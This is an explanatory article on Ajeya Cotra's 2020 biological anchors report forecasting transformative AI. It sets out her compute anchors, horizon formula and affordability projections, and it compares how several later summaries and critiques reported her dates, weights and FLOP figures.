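# How Summaries, Explainers and Critiques Conveyed the 2020 Biological Anchors Report on AI Timelines

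## The 2020 report, its assumptions and the main write-ups

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* is a draft report on when to expect transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), dated it July 2020 and posted it online in four parts that September. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI by comparison with human brains, childhoods, genomes and evolutionary history, then projected when a developer could pay for it. Her central estimate was around 2050. The report runs to over 200 pages with its appendices, and most people who know the estimate got it from someone else's summary or critique.

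### The question and the four inputs

Cotra asked in which year an AI project might be able to get enough computation to train a "transformative model", rather than asking directly when transformative AI would arrive. Anson Ho quotes her question in an explainer for the research group Epoch AI. A transformative model is a single AI model that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did if many copies of it ran at once. Cotra took this to mean that the world economy's growth would rise from about 3% a year to about 30%.

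The question leaves out a good deal, including the possibility that transformative effects could come from many specialised systems instead of one big model, and that a developer with enough computers might still lack the data. Cotra focused on computation because it seemed the resource most likely to hold developers back. Ho gives some of the reasons in the Epoch AI explainer. Researchers had proposed many of the successful AI designs decades before hardware was powerful enough to make them competitive. AI models also improve fairly regularly as developers use more computation to train them.

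Computation is also easy to count. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. The numbers are so large that they usually appear in forms like 1e16, a 1 followed by 16 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

Four inputs go into the answer:

- The 2020 training requirement is the computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, allowing researchers roughly two to five years to work out how. Cotra gave it as a probability distribution, not a single figure.
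- Algorithmic progress is the fall in that requirement as researchers find better methods. Cotra assumed a halving every two to three years, up to a limit.
- The price of computation sets how many FLOP a dollar buys. Cotra assumed that the number would double every 2.5 years and level off after about six orders of magnitude.
- Willingness to spend is the most that any project would pay for one training run. Cotra put it at $1 billion in 2025 and had it double every two years after that, with a ceiling at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

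Of the four inputs, Cotra spent most of her time on the training requirement, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, a critical post of February 2022. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute later compared the other three with the predictions of a forecasting tournament in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, and their footnotes quote Cotra on her own confidence. She had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Of all her numerical estimates, she thought the price forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken", because semiconductor professionals write detailed forecasts of such things and she had neither read them nor interviewed any hardware experts. She did not mean that prices were the most uncertain input.

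### The six anchors

The training requirement was the hard part because nobody had trained a transformative model, which left no trend to extend. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that a finite amount of computation can produce general intelligence, and looked for ways to measure how much. There is no single right way. One can count what a brain does while a child grows up, or what all brains did while evolution was producing ours, or one can start from how powerful the adult brain is and ask what it would cost to train an artificial network of that power. Cotra ended up with six hypotheses, the "biological anchors" of the title:

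- Lifetime anchor. Training takes about as much computation as a human brain performs from birth to age 32, multiplied by roughly 1,000. A brain doing 1e15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds performs 1e24 FLOP. Cotra added the multiplier largely because AI systems already needed far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime.
- Evolution anchor. Training takes about as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons. Cotra pictured the average ancestor as something like a nematode, a tiny worm, with 1e21 of them alive at any time and each doing 10,000 FLOP per second. Over 1e16 seconds that comes to 1e41 FLOP.
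- Short horizon neural network anchor. The model is about as computationally powerful as the brain, developers train it much as they trained networks in 2020, and between 1 and 1,000 seconds of experience are enough to tell whether a change to the model helped.
- Medium horizon neural network anchor. The model is the same, but telling whether a change helped takes between 1,000 and 1 million seconds, or 17 minutes to 12 days.
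- Long horizon neural network anchor. The model is again the same, and the wait is between 1 million and 1 billion seconds, or 12 days to 32 years.
- Genome anchor. The model computes as fast as the brain but has only about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, some 750 million, and the wait is between 1 and 32 years. The thought behind it is that evolution searched through compact genomes that code for large brains, not through large brains directly, and that engineers might manage the same.

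The central estimates run from about 1e28 FLOP for the lifetime anchor to about 1e41 for the evolution anchor, and Cotra put most of the weight on the neural network anchors. She regarded the long horizon anchor as a "naive default" that errs on the conservative side. Using a neural network anchor that requires less compute means assuming either that a model can be transformative without learning over long stretches of time, or that developers will find a shortcut to teaching it.

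She also reduced the probability of the lowest compute requirements. If 1e24 or 1e25 FLOP were enough, a large company could already have afforded to train a transformative model, and presumably one would have, given how much money it could make. She therefore assigned about zero probability to requirements below 1e23 FLOP, the amount DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, its system for playing the video game StarCraft. Between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP, she reduced the probability gradually. These changes removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short horizon anchor's, and barely affected the others.

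This argument is rough and depends on markets being good at spotting a technology nobody has yet built. One early reader on the forum where Cotra posted the report objected that recent progress should also count against the hypotheses that require the most compute, since deep learning was doing much better than one would expect if it still needed fifteen more orders of magnitude of compute.

Cotra then combined the six distributions into one, weighting each by how plausible she found it. She reserved 10% of the probability for the possibility that the requirement is higher than any of the anchors would suggest. If so, she assumed, transformative AI would not arrive this century.

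### The formula for the neural network anchors

The three neural network anchors share one formula, which Cotra writes as

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes the model to process as much data as a human processes in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a subjective second for a language model is however long it takes to process three or four words. Cotra's central value for F is about 1e16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the human brain, because she judged that artificial designs in 2020 needed more computation than natural ones.

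H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much data, measured in subjective seconds, the model must process before one can tell whether a change to it helped or hurt. The short, medium and long horizon anchors differ only in H. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty and thought any value from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible.

The term in brackets is the number of horizons the model must go through in training, so each horizon works like one data point. P is the number of parameters, the values inside a network that training adjusts. K and α are constants that describe how the amount of data needed grows with model size. Cotra took them from theory and from measurements on existing networks. She gave α a central value of about 0.8, which means that doubling the number of parameters multiplies the number of data points by about 1.7. She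 uses 1,700 for K in the one calculation she writes out.

Cotra's central value for P is about 3e14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. She derived it from F. A typical network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input. A model working at human speed would need to process about 0.1 to 10 inputs per second, a range Cotra supported with synapse firing rates, the speed of speech and reading, and human reaction times. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model that runs at 1e16 FLOP per second would have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. Cotra expected developers to keep the count down, because models with fewer parameters need less data, and she settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second.

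Because P follows from F, the size of the model enters the formula twice. A model that takes ten times as much compute to run per subjective second also has ten times the parameters, so it needs about six times as many data points and about 60 times as much compute to train. The horizon length, H, enters only once, but raising it from one second to one year multiplies the training compute by about 30 million.

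With the central values, K × P^α is about 6.5e14 data points, and a horizon of one subjective second requires about 6.5e30 FLOP. The requirement grows in proportion to the horizon. Cotra's own medians for the three anchors are lower than this calculation implies, by a factor of 2 to 20. She multiplied whole probability distributions, some of them skewed, and the median of the result need not equal the product of the medians.

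She also tried the formula on something much smaller than a transformative model: an AI that could pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She supposed a horizon of one hour (3,600 subjective seconds), and a model somewhere between a bee and a mouse in size, with 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. The answer is about 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million at 1e17 FLOP per dollar. That was a lot of money for a skill of little commercial value, and so it did not surprise her that nobody had shown it. (The printed calculation has 1e11 where the number of parameters belongs, which would give a figure almost twenty times as high. Her answer is the right one for 3e9 parameters.)

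The same example gave her a reason to doubt the genome anchor. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. If the amount of training depended on the genome, an AI that learns games this way would have cost only two or three million dollars, and someone should have built one by 2020.

### When a project could afford the training run

Comparing the cost of the training run with the largest budget, year by year, turns a compute requirement into a date. For example, a run requiring 1e33 FLOP, which lies between the central estimates for the short and medium horizon anchors, would have cost $1e16 in 2020 at 1e17 FLOP per dollar. That is ten thousand trillion dollars, more than a hundred times the output of the world economy. In this example, better algorithms halve the cost every 2.5 years, cheaper hardware halves it again over the same period, and the largest budget starts at $1 billion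 in 2025 and doubles every two years.

| Year | Cost of the training run | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $625 trillion | $1 billion |
| 2030 | $39 trillion | $5.7 billion |
| 2035 | $2.4 trillion | $32 billion |
| 2040 | $153 billion | $181 billion |

By 2040, each of the two trends has halved the cost eight times, dividing it by 65,536 in total. The budget overtakes the cost shortly before then.

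These inputs agree well with Cotra's. She uses the same starting price, 1e17 FLOP per dollar, in the video game example, and it also fits her figures for AlphaStar, about 1e23 FLOP for about $1 million. She considers that price optimistic, though, even for a well-optimised training run in 2020. The halving time for hardware prices and the doubling time for budgets are the values Ho reports in the Epoch AI explainer. For algorithms, 2.5 years is the middle of Cotra's range. The choice within that range matters little here, since a halving time of two years brings the crossing forward to 2038 and one of three years delays it to the end of 2040. Without any algorithmic progress, however, the run would still cost $39 trillion in 2040.

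The budget of $1 billion in 2025 was a bold guess at the time. In a passage Hadshar quotes, Cotra thought the most expensive unpublished training runs of 2020 had cost perhaps $2 million to $8 million. She therefore expected spending to rise more than a hundredfold in five years, and more slowly after 2025.

In Cotra's model, all three trends flatten as they approach a maximum, which the table leaves out. The limit on spending, 1% of US GDP, is the nearest. If the US economy, at about $21 trillion in 2020, grows by 3% a year, that limit will be nearly $380 billion in 2040, about twice the budget in the table. A budget that kept doubling every two years would reach the limit around 2043. The limit on algorithmic progress ranges from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100,000, depending on the anchor, and the example uses a factor of 256.

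While the trends hold, the gap between cost and budget narrows by a factor of about 2.5 each year, so a requirement ten times as large delays the date when the budget meets the cost by only about two and a half years. Once spending reaches its ceiling, the same tenfold increase adds closer to four years. This is why anchors that differ by thirteen orders of magnitude can still produce a forecast measured in decades. When two accounts of the report differ by a factor of ten in a FLOP figure, the difference may shift the forecast by only a few years.

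Cotra used a probability distribution for the amount of computation required, rather than a single figure like the 1e33 in the example. For each year, she shifted the distribution downwards to account for algorithmic progress, then worked out what share of it fell below the amount of computation the largest budget would buy. That share is the probability that a project could afford to train a transformative model by then. This is not quite the same as the probability that transformative AI exists by then, and Cotra made a separate judgement to get from one to the other.

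### The terms of release

Cotra released the report informally. She put its four parts on Google Docs and announced them on a discussion forum in a short note, *Draft report on AI timelines*, which asked for feedback. She wrote that most of her effort so far had gone into the structure of the framework and that the particular numbers were "very much in flux". She had written most of the text before July and had not fully incorporated the comments she had received since. She added that the report might well contain errors and that its conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view".

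For these reasons she asked people not to share the report widely in a "low-bandwidth way", such as posting just the key graphs on Facebook or Twitter. Cotra repeats the request in a notice at the top of the report, where she says she was making the draft public to gather feedback, to inform thinking in the effective altruism community (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers) and to let others build on the work. She adds that the project grew out of discussions with two technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and warns readers not to attribute its conclusions to them.

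The scope of the request was unclear. One reader asked whether posting the draft on a public forum already contradicted it. Others thought Cotra was worried about one-line summaries in places where they could go viral, and assumed that longer, more careful discussion was welcome. Rohin Shah, who wrote the earliest substantial summary, posted a version of it under Cotra's announcement but left out the graphs because they were still changing and easy to share.

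Cotra released the model with the report, as a Python notebook and a spreadsheet. Readers who disagreed with an input could change it and see how that affected the date. She also supplied three completed versions, with a best guess, a conservative forecast and an aggressive forecast.

### The main write-ups

- October 2020: Rohin Shah, editor of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, gave a whole issue to a technical summary, with his own opinion and his own changes to the inputs.
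- August 2021: Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wrote what he called a "layperson-compatible summary", *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes.
- December 2021: Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, to which Karnofsky responded the same month with *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*.
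- February 2022: Scott Alexander retold both the report and the dispute for a general readership in *Biological Anchors*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten.
- June 2022: Anson Ho published his explainer for Epoch AI, which sets out the structure of the model in diagrams.
- 2022: nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, wrote a critique of the report.
- February 2026: Alexander looked back in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, where he credits Cotra with getting much of the framework right and judges her date, in the 2050s, no longer plausible.

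## Dates, weights and compute figures in the summaries

The numbers people quote from the report depend on which summary they read. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, puts the short horizon anchor at 1e30 FLOP, while Ho, writing for Epoch AI, puts it at 1e32. Ho also gives the long horizon anchor more weight than the short one, whereas Shah and Alexander give it less. Checking these figures against Cotra's text shows who copied her correctly, but not what readers remembered. Readers may remember "2052" only as "around the middle of the century", and may forget incorrect weights by the next day.

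Two of the summaries try to cover the whole calculation. Shah published his in issue 121 of his newsletter on 14 October 2020, a few weeks after Cotra posted *Draft report on AI timelines*. He spends some 3,000 words explaining the derivation one input at a time before giving his own opinion. He also posted a version under Cotra's announcement, in a thread where she was answering questions, and the weights she mentions in her replies to other readers match his.

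Ho's explainer is about as long and came out in June 2022. He suspected that few people had read the report in full or knew its assumptions, so he drew the argument as diagrams, with boxes that link to the relevant passages. He thanks Cotra for detailed feedback, though she did not catch every error, as the weights below show.

### Headline dates

Some of the disagreement over dates arises because Cotra's model estimates when a training run for TAI would become affordable, while her own judgement was about when TAI would arrive. The table lists the two estimates separately.

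| | Cotra's model: training run affordable | Cotra's judgement: TAI | Shah | Karnofsky | Alexander | Ho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 2031 | 2031 to 2036 | – | – | 2031 | 2031 |
| Chance by 2036 | – | 18% | – | over 10% | – | – |
| 50% chance | 2052 | about 2050 | 2052 for the run, 2050 for TAI | about 2055 | 2052 | 2052, rounded to 2050 |
| Chance by 2100 | 78% | about 80% | – | about 80% | almost 80% | 78% |
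| Aggressive and conservative medians | – | 2040 and 2090 | 2040 and 2080 | – | – | – |

Ho explains the change from 2052 to 2050 as rounding to avoid suggesting too much precision. Shah gives more of the reasoning. TAI could arrive after the training run becomes affordable, because developers also need data and training environments, because problems such as unreliability may take years to fix, or because regulation or a catastrophe could stall research. It could arrive earlier if several cheaper systems did the job together, or if a model that was superhuman at some things and poor at others were enough. Cotra guessed that these considerations roughly cancel out at the median.

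They don't cancel out at every date. In the near term there is little time to find a cheaper route, so Cotra regarded the model's early probabilities as too high and its late ones as too low. The model reaches 10% in 2031, but in reply to a reader under *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra said it implied a 10% chance of TAI by some year between 2031 and 2036. Alexander and Ho both give 2031 as the 10% date for TAI. They copied the number correctly but mislabeled it, an error of up to five years at the 10% level and two at the median.

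Karnofsky's figures in Cold Takes look different mainly because he picked different years. None of the other three summaries gives a probability for 2036, so his "over 10%" for that year can only be compared with Cotra's own figures. Part 4 of the report gives 18% as the best guess for 2036. A straight line between the model's 10% in 2031 and its 47% in 2050 gives about 20%. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled her estimate as roughly 15%, which is lower than 18%, but she also thought near-term figures should be lower. Karnofsky's "over 10%" is consistent with all of these figures, but it is also consistent with 11%.

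Karnofsky's date of 2055 for a chance of about 50% is harder to explain. Around the median, the model's probability rises by about 1.5 percentage points a year, so it should be 54% or 55% by 2055, which can fairly be rounded to "about 50%". But if 2055 is read as a median, it is three years later than the model's and five years later than Cotra's own. Karnofsky says he prefers to err on the conservative side in estimates like this, which may explain the later date.

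The figures for 2100 differ only in rounding. Cotra reserved 10% for requirements beyond all the anchors, so the model's probability cannot exceed 90% before 2100, and Ho's table puts the date for a 90% chance after 2100.

Of the four, only Shah gives dates for the aggressive and conservative forecasts. Karnofsky mentions that the estimates range from aggressive to conservative but doesn't date either end. Shah's aggressive date, 2040, matches the report, where Cotra calls it her "most aggressive plausible median", but his conservative date, 2080, differs from the figure of about 2090 in Part 4. Either he made a mistake or Cotra, who had warned that she might edit the draft, changed the figure later. She also thought that a probability of TAI by 2036 anywhere from about 2% to about 45% could be defensible, and that her own probability for the century might end up anywhere from 60% to 90%.

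Leaving out this range matters more to the reader than any of the discrepancies between the headline dates, because the medians in the summaries lie within five years of each other, while the two medians that Cotra considered plausible are fifty years apart. When Alexander returned to the subject on Astral Codex Ten in 2026, he remembered a forecast "centered around the 2050s", which fits the model's 2052 a little better than it fits Cotra's own 2050.

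### The weights

The next table gives each anchor's weight and the computation it requires, in FLOP. The last column covers the appendix on the report in the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) textbook. H is the effective horizon length in seconds.

| Anchor | Cotra | Shah | Alexander | Ho | CeSIA's *Forecasting* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 20%, 1e31 | 20%, H × 1e30 | 20%, 1e30 | 15%, 1e32 | 15%, 1e32 |
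| Medium horizon | 30%, 3e34 | 30%, H × 1e30 | 30%, 1e33 | 30%, 3e34 | 30%, 1e34 |
| Long horizon | 15%, 1e38 | 15%, H × 1e30 | 15%, 1e36 | 20%, 1e37 | 20%, 1e37 |
| Genome | 10%, 3e33 | 10%, no figure | 10%, 1e33 | 10%, 1e33 | 10%, 1e33 |
| Lifetime | 5%, 1e28 | 5%, 1e24 | 5%, 1e24 | 5%, 1e28 | 5%, 1e28 |
| Evolution | 10%, 1e41 | 10%, 1e41 | 10%, 1e41 | 10%, 1e41 | 10%, 1e41 |
| None of them | 10% | 10% | – | 10% | – |

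Shah and Alexander report the horizon weights correctly, and Ho does not. In the final section of Part 3, Cotra puts the chance that the evolution anchor or one requiring less compute would work at 90%, and the chance for the long horizon anchor or one requiring less compute at 80%. She then assigns 5% to the lifetime anchor, 20% to the short horizon anchor, 10% to the genome anchor and 30% to the medium horizon anchor, which she considers the most likely. Subtracting that total of 65% from the 80% leaves 15% for the long horizon anchor.

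Cotra's comments on the forum confirm this. She told one reader that her best guess gave the short horizon and lifetime anchors 25% between them, which is consistent with 20% for the short horizon but not with 15%. She told another that she gave the long horizon anchor less weight than the short one because the hypotheses requiring the most computation seemed to fit the evidence less well. Ho's version reverses the order, so a reader would conclude that Cotra thought the long horizon hypothesis more likely than the short horizon one.

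The slip is easy to miss because the three weights still add up to 65%, the total Ho gives. It did not affect his dates, which are the ones Cotra's model produces with the correct weights. If Cotra had used Ho's weights, 5% of the probability would have moved from the short horizon anchor to the long one. That would have lowered the forecast for any given year by at most five percentage points and delayed the median by at most about three years.

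CeSIA repeats the reversed weights and cites Ho for them. It also copies his sentence saying that "at the time of writing (May 2022)" machine learning designs did not look much like the human genome, including the date. CeSIA then repeats his claim that Cotra therefore adjusted the genome anchor towards requiring more computation. She made no noticeable adjustment of that kind. Her correction for levels of computation that developers could already afford removed less than 5% of the anchor's probability, and her doubts about the anchor are reflected in its low weight. A student who checked CeSIA's textbook against Ho's explainer would find that the two agreed.

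The six weights in Alexander's list add up to 90%, because the list leaves out the 10% that Cotra set aside for requirements beyond all the anchors.

### The neural network and genome figures

None of the summaries gives all three of Cotra's medians for the neural network anchors, which are 1e31, 3e34 and 1e38 FLOP. Ho's figures are close and probably differ because of rounding. The median horizon is 32 seconds for the short anchor, 8.8 hours for the medium one and about a year for the long one. Each horizon is 1,000 times the previous one, so the compute medians should also be 1,000 times apart. If the medium anchor's median is 3e34 FLOP, the other two should be about 3e31 and 3e37.

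In orders of magnitude, 3 is almost exactly halfway between 1 and 10, so 3e31 can be rounded to either 1e31 or 1e32, and 3e37 to either 1e37 or 1e38. Cotra's printed medians fit rounding down for the short horizon and up for the long, and Ho's fit the reverse. Ho's higher figure for the short horizon could also reflect Cotra's correction for already affordable levels of computation, which cut off the bottom 10% of that distribution and so raised its median. Three of the summaries gave Cotra's 3e33 for the genome anchor as 1e33, though 1e34 would have been about as accurate.

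Shah's and Ho's summaries are more accurate than Cotra's report on one figure, the lower limit of the long horizon. Both put it at 1 million seconds, or 12 days, while the report gives 8.8 hours. Starting at 8.8 hours would put the median at about two months, but Cotra states a median of one year. That median requires a lower limit of 1 million seconds, as does her remark that each of the three categories covers three orders of magnitude.

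Alexander's 1e30, 1e33 and 1e36 come from Shah's simplified calculation, which multiplies the horizon in seconds by a constant. Shah first got a constant of 1e29 by multiplying the median inputs, for a model that performs 1e16 FLOP per subjective second and needs 1e13 data points. He noticed that Cotra's distributions were centred nearer 1e30 and suspected that the difference arose because he had multiplied medians while she had multiplied distributions. Dividing each of her published medians by its median horizon gives about 3e29, 1e30 and 3e30, which supports the 1e30 figure.

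Using the constants from Cotra's video game example would also change Shah's multiplier from 1e29 to 6.5e30. Both are reasonable attempts to reproduce the calculation by hand, but 1e29 is ten times lower than the report's central value and 6.5e30 is more than six times higher.

Alexander adopted the formula H × 1e30 and said that Cotra considers horizons of "a few minutes, a few hours, and a few years". But his three results are the formula's unadjusted outputs for one second, 17 minutes and 12 days, the shortest horizon in each category. Three minutes, three hours and three years would give about 2e32, 1e34 and 1e38. His figures are below Cotra's medians by factors of 10, 30 and 100.

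Karnofsky gives no FLOP figures, but he says in Cold Takes that training a model ten times the size of the brain, on tasks where each attempt takes days, weeks or months, would cost something like a million trillion dollars. At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, that is 1e35 FLOP, a little above the medium horizon median. By Shah's formula, that much compute corresponds to attempts lasting about a day, the short end of Karnofsky's range, and attempts lasting months would cost at least fifty times as much.

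The evolution anchor is the only figure everyone agrees on, though not everyone reaches it the same way. Alexander puts the number of animals alive at any time at a tenth of Cotra's figure, and the computation each animal performs at ten times hers.

### The lifetime anchor before and after adjustment

The largest gap is in the lifetime anchor, where Alexander's figure of 1e24 FLOP is 10,000 times lower than Cotra's median. His figure comes from the report, but it is only the raw count for one human brain up to the age of 32. Cotra multiplies it by 1,000 to get 1e27, and her correction for levels of computation that developers could already afford raises the median to 1e28.

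Cotra admits she chose the factor of 1,000 "somewhat arbitrarily", but she had reasons to want a large one. The language model GPT-3 had trained on roughly 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading. AlphaStar had played StarCraft for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes, and OpenAI's system had played the video game Dota for the equivalent of 200. Paul Christiano had also compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the human versions tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture.

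An earlier version of the anchor had no such factor. A forum reader remembered a February presentation in which the combined distribution had two separate peaks, and asked Cotra whether that was right. She replied that at the time she had assumed about one lifetime's worth of computation, but had since moved to about 1,000 lifetimes' worth because the original version seemed much less likely. Alexander's figure therefore matches the version Cotra had already dropped.

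Alexander also bases an argument on the 1e24 figure. He puts the lowest estimate at 1e24 and the highest at 1e41, observes that the anchors span seventeen orders of magnitude, and notes that a pessimist might say they barely constrain our expectations. With Cotra's adjusted median, the span is thirteen orders of magnitude. That is still enormous, and the pessimist's complaint still applies, but Alexander overstates the range by a factor of 10,000. Shah also quotes the 1e24 and adds that Cotra adjusted it upwards because human artefacts tend to be worse than natural ones, but does not say by how much.

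Ho gives the final figure correctly, but his explanation skips a step. He says that plugging in the brain's FLOP per second suggests about 1e27. That calculation gives 1e24, which Cotra multiplies by 1,000 to get 1e27. Ho then argues that 1e27 is too low, partly because human technology is usually less efficient than nature. That is already one of Cotra's reasons for the factor of 1,000, so a reader would wrongly think she had applied the argument on top of the 1e27.

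CeSIA's textbook adds a worked example that exposes the missing step. It assumes 86 billion neurons, each performing 1,000 operations per second, which gives about 9e22 operations over 32 years and about 2e23 over an eighty-year life. The text then gives Ho's 1e27 without explaining the remaining factor of several thousand. Part of the gap arises because the example's brain is about twelve times slower than the one Cotra assumed, and the rest comes from her multiplier.

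### What the gaps are worth in years

A factor of ten moves the date by only two and a half to four years, so differences of this size look smaller when converted into dates. The table below applies the report's rates to each author's central figures and assumes that algorithms improve at the middle rate in Cotra's range. It ignores the gradual flattening of the hardware and algorithm trends, which would delay the later dates further.

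| Anchor | Cotra's figure | Alexander's figure | Ho's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2027 | by 2021 | 2027 |
| Short horizon | 2035 | 2032 | 2037 |
| Genome | 2041 | 2040 | 2040 |
| Medium horizon | 2044 | 2040 | 2044 |
| Long horizon | 2058 | 2050 | 2054 |

All of Ho's dates are within four years of Cotra's. Alexander's are always earlier, by about three years for the short horizon and eight for the long one. The long-horizon gap is larger because a hundredfold error there falls entirely in the period when spending can no longer grow quickly. For the lifetime anchor, a factor of 10,000 changes the date by only about six years, because Cotra expected budgets to rise more than a hundredfold between 2020 and 2025.

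These shifts did not affect the headline forecasts, because Alexander and Ho took their dates from Cotra's model rather than calculating them from the figures they printed. Alexander could therefore misstate all three neural network anchors and still report the right median. The errors would matter to a reader redoing the calculation from his post. At his figure of 1e24 FLOP, the lifetime anchor implies a training run costing $10 million at 2020 prices. The reader would have to conclude that 5% of the forecast rested on a hypothesis already all but refuted when Alexander wrote in 2022. At Cotra's figure of 1e28 FLOP, the run would have cost $100 billion in 2020, and nobody had yet tried anything close to that.

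## How the summaries explained effective horizon length

Effective horizon length, the input that separates the short, medium and long horizon anchors, was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. Karnofsky noted in Cold Takes that her technical reviewers found it the most contentious part of the analysis. It is also hard to explain in plain words, and each summary explained it differently.

### What the horizon measures

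Training repeatedly makes small changes to a model, and the effective horizon length is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change helped. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a blog post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes Cotra's full definition, which is the average amount needed to judge a change with a given level of confidence.

Several things can lengthen the horizon. The consequences of an action may take a long time to appear or depend partly on luck. Rewards may be rare or only roughly measure the real goal. Some very important situations may come up rarely.

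Cotra's central values give 6.5e30 FLOP for a horizon of one second, 6.5e33 for 17 minutes, 6.5e36 for 12 days and 6.5e39 for 32 years. The model is the same size and receives the same number of signals in all four cases, but with each increase in horizon it has to act for a thousand times longer before each signal.

A task's effective horizon can be much shorter than the task itself. Cotra illustrates this with a model that answers customer service calls. A developer would train a language model on internet text, then train it to predict what human representatives said in transcripts of recorded calls. On live calls, the model would read a transcript as the customer spoke, and a speech program would voice its replies. Customers or supervisors would rate its service, and the developer would train it further on the ratings.

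Cotra expected the effective horizon length for handling customer calls to be substantially shorter than a call, which lasts a few minutes, and considered the full length of a call a conservative estimate. Much of the training goes into producing sensible English, and the model can learn something about that from every word. The right reply also tends to depend on what the customer has just said, regardless of what happens later in the call.

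OpenAI's Dota system is a real example of this. A game takes about 20 minutes, but the system learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

### Why a transformative model might need a long horizon

Cotra thought that models with short horizons could automate more than 5% of valuable human work, or make it much more efficient. But Cotra argued that to speed up the growth of the world economy tenfold, a model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, because it would either be replacing workers in all sorts of jobs or doing research in areas its training data did not cover.

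The networks of 2020, which trained on many human lifetimes' worth of experience, were very far from this. Professional StarCraft players need only a few years of practice. Despite all the text it was trained on, GPT-3 was still much less useful than a person in almost every job that involves language.

Cotra doubted that researchers would close this gap by writing a better learning algorithm by hand. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts a network's parameters slightly after each batch of data, and decades of use had not made it dramatically more efficient. She thought meta-learning more likely, in which a developer uses the inefficient method to find a model that itself learns more efficiently. Anim, brains evolved in a similar way, and each comparison between one kind of brain and another took a generation, usually months or years. If developers have to make the same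 kind of comparison, each training signal could take as long. Cotra imagined a model spending a few subjective years, perhaps a few hours of real time, trying to prove a theorem or write a novel before a person judged the result.

Her reason for a long horizon is that it takes a long time to tell a good learner from a bad one. This has little to do with how long people's projects last.

She also listed ways to get around the problem:

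- People can reward behaviour that is likely to pay off later, as parents do with homework.
- A model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together.
- Skills may carry over from short problems to long ones, as the rules of arithmetic do.
- Long-term behaviour may be simple enough to learn from a few examples.

The effective horizon depends on how much of the training has to be slow. If 1% of the data must go to skills that take a year to judge, the average horizon is at least three and a half days, even if the rest takes no time. Cotra also tried a model with ten timescales, from one second to 32 years. A fixed share of the data goes to the shortest timescale, the same share of what remains goes to the next, and so on. A share of 80% gives an effective horizon of 15 minutes, and a share of 20% gives 4.4 years. The computation needed for training differs by a factor of about 150,000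 between the two, and Cotra did not know which was closer to the truth.

### How the write-ups put it

Karnofsky writes about "task type" instead of effective horizon length. A model learns a task by trying it many times, and each try uses computation. His examples in Cold Takes are sorting pictures of cats and dogs (a second of thought for a person), solving a logic puzzle (several minutes), and writing a scientific paper (sometimes months). The examples convey, without a formula, that a million tries at an hour-long task take more computation than a million tries at a one-second task.

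He also warns that a long task may be a series of short ones. A model that has had a million tries at writing the next sentence of an essay might write whole essays by repeating that step, without training on a complete essay. So it is crucial whether the hardest tasks can be split up like this. This is the same point as in the customer service example, and Karnofsky makes it more simply than Cotra does.

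Karnofsky leaves out Cotra's main reason for thinking that splitting long tasks into shorter ones might not be enough, which is that meta-learning could make the horizon years long. He does mention meta-learning, but as a possible shortcut that would make training cheaper than Cotra expected. His readers learn that hard tasks take a long time and that long tasks can often be divided, so they can easily agree with his view that the report's treatment of task type is too conservative.

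Describing tasks by how long a person has to think also changes the concept a little. Karnofsky predicted what models would be able to do, expecting that they would soon be able to learn anything a human can do with about one second of thought. Cotra's formula uses the horizon to estimate how much compute it takes to train a model.

Ho's explainer for Epoch AI stays much closer to the original. It gives Cotra's definition almost word for word, leaving out only the confidence level, which hardly matters to a general reader. His only example, in a footnote, is a model that reads a sentence and answers true or false, where the horizon might be the length of the sentence. The example is correct, but it can't show the difference between task length and horizon length because the two are equal here. Ho also doesn't explain why a transformative model might need a horizon of a year.

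Alexander's 2022 post describes the horizon as the delay before a reward is known. This description is easy to understand and covers the most important cause of long horizons, but it leaves out luck, unreliable rewards and rare situations, which can all make a model need more data even when the reward is immediate.

Cotra simplified effective horizon length in much the same way in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. She said the question was what counts as one data point. For a language model, it might be predicting a single word. For a StarCraft model, it might be a ten-minute game that ends in a win or a loss. It could also be an hour spent on a college maths problem before checking the answer at the back of the book. The extreme case is an animal's whole life, by the end of which the animal has either reproduced or not. Her examples make the idea easier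 to picture than any of the written summaries do.

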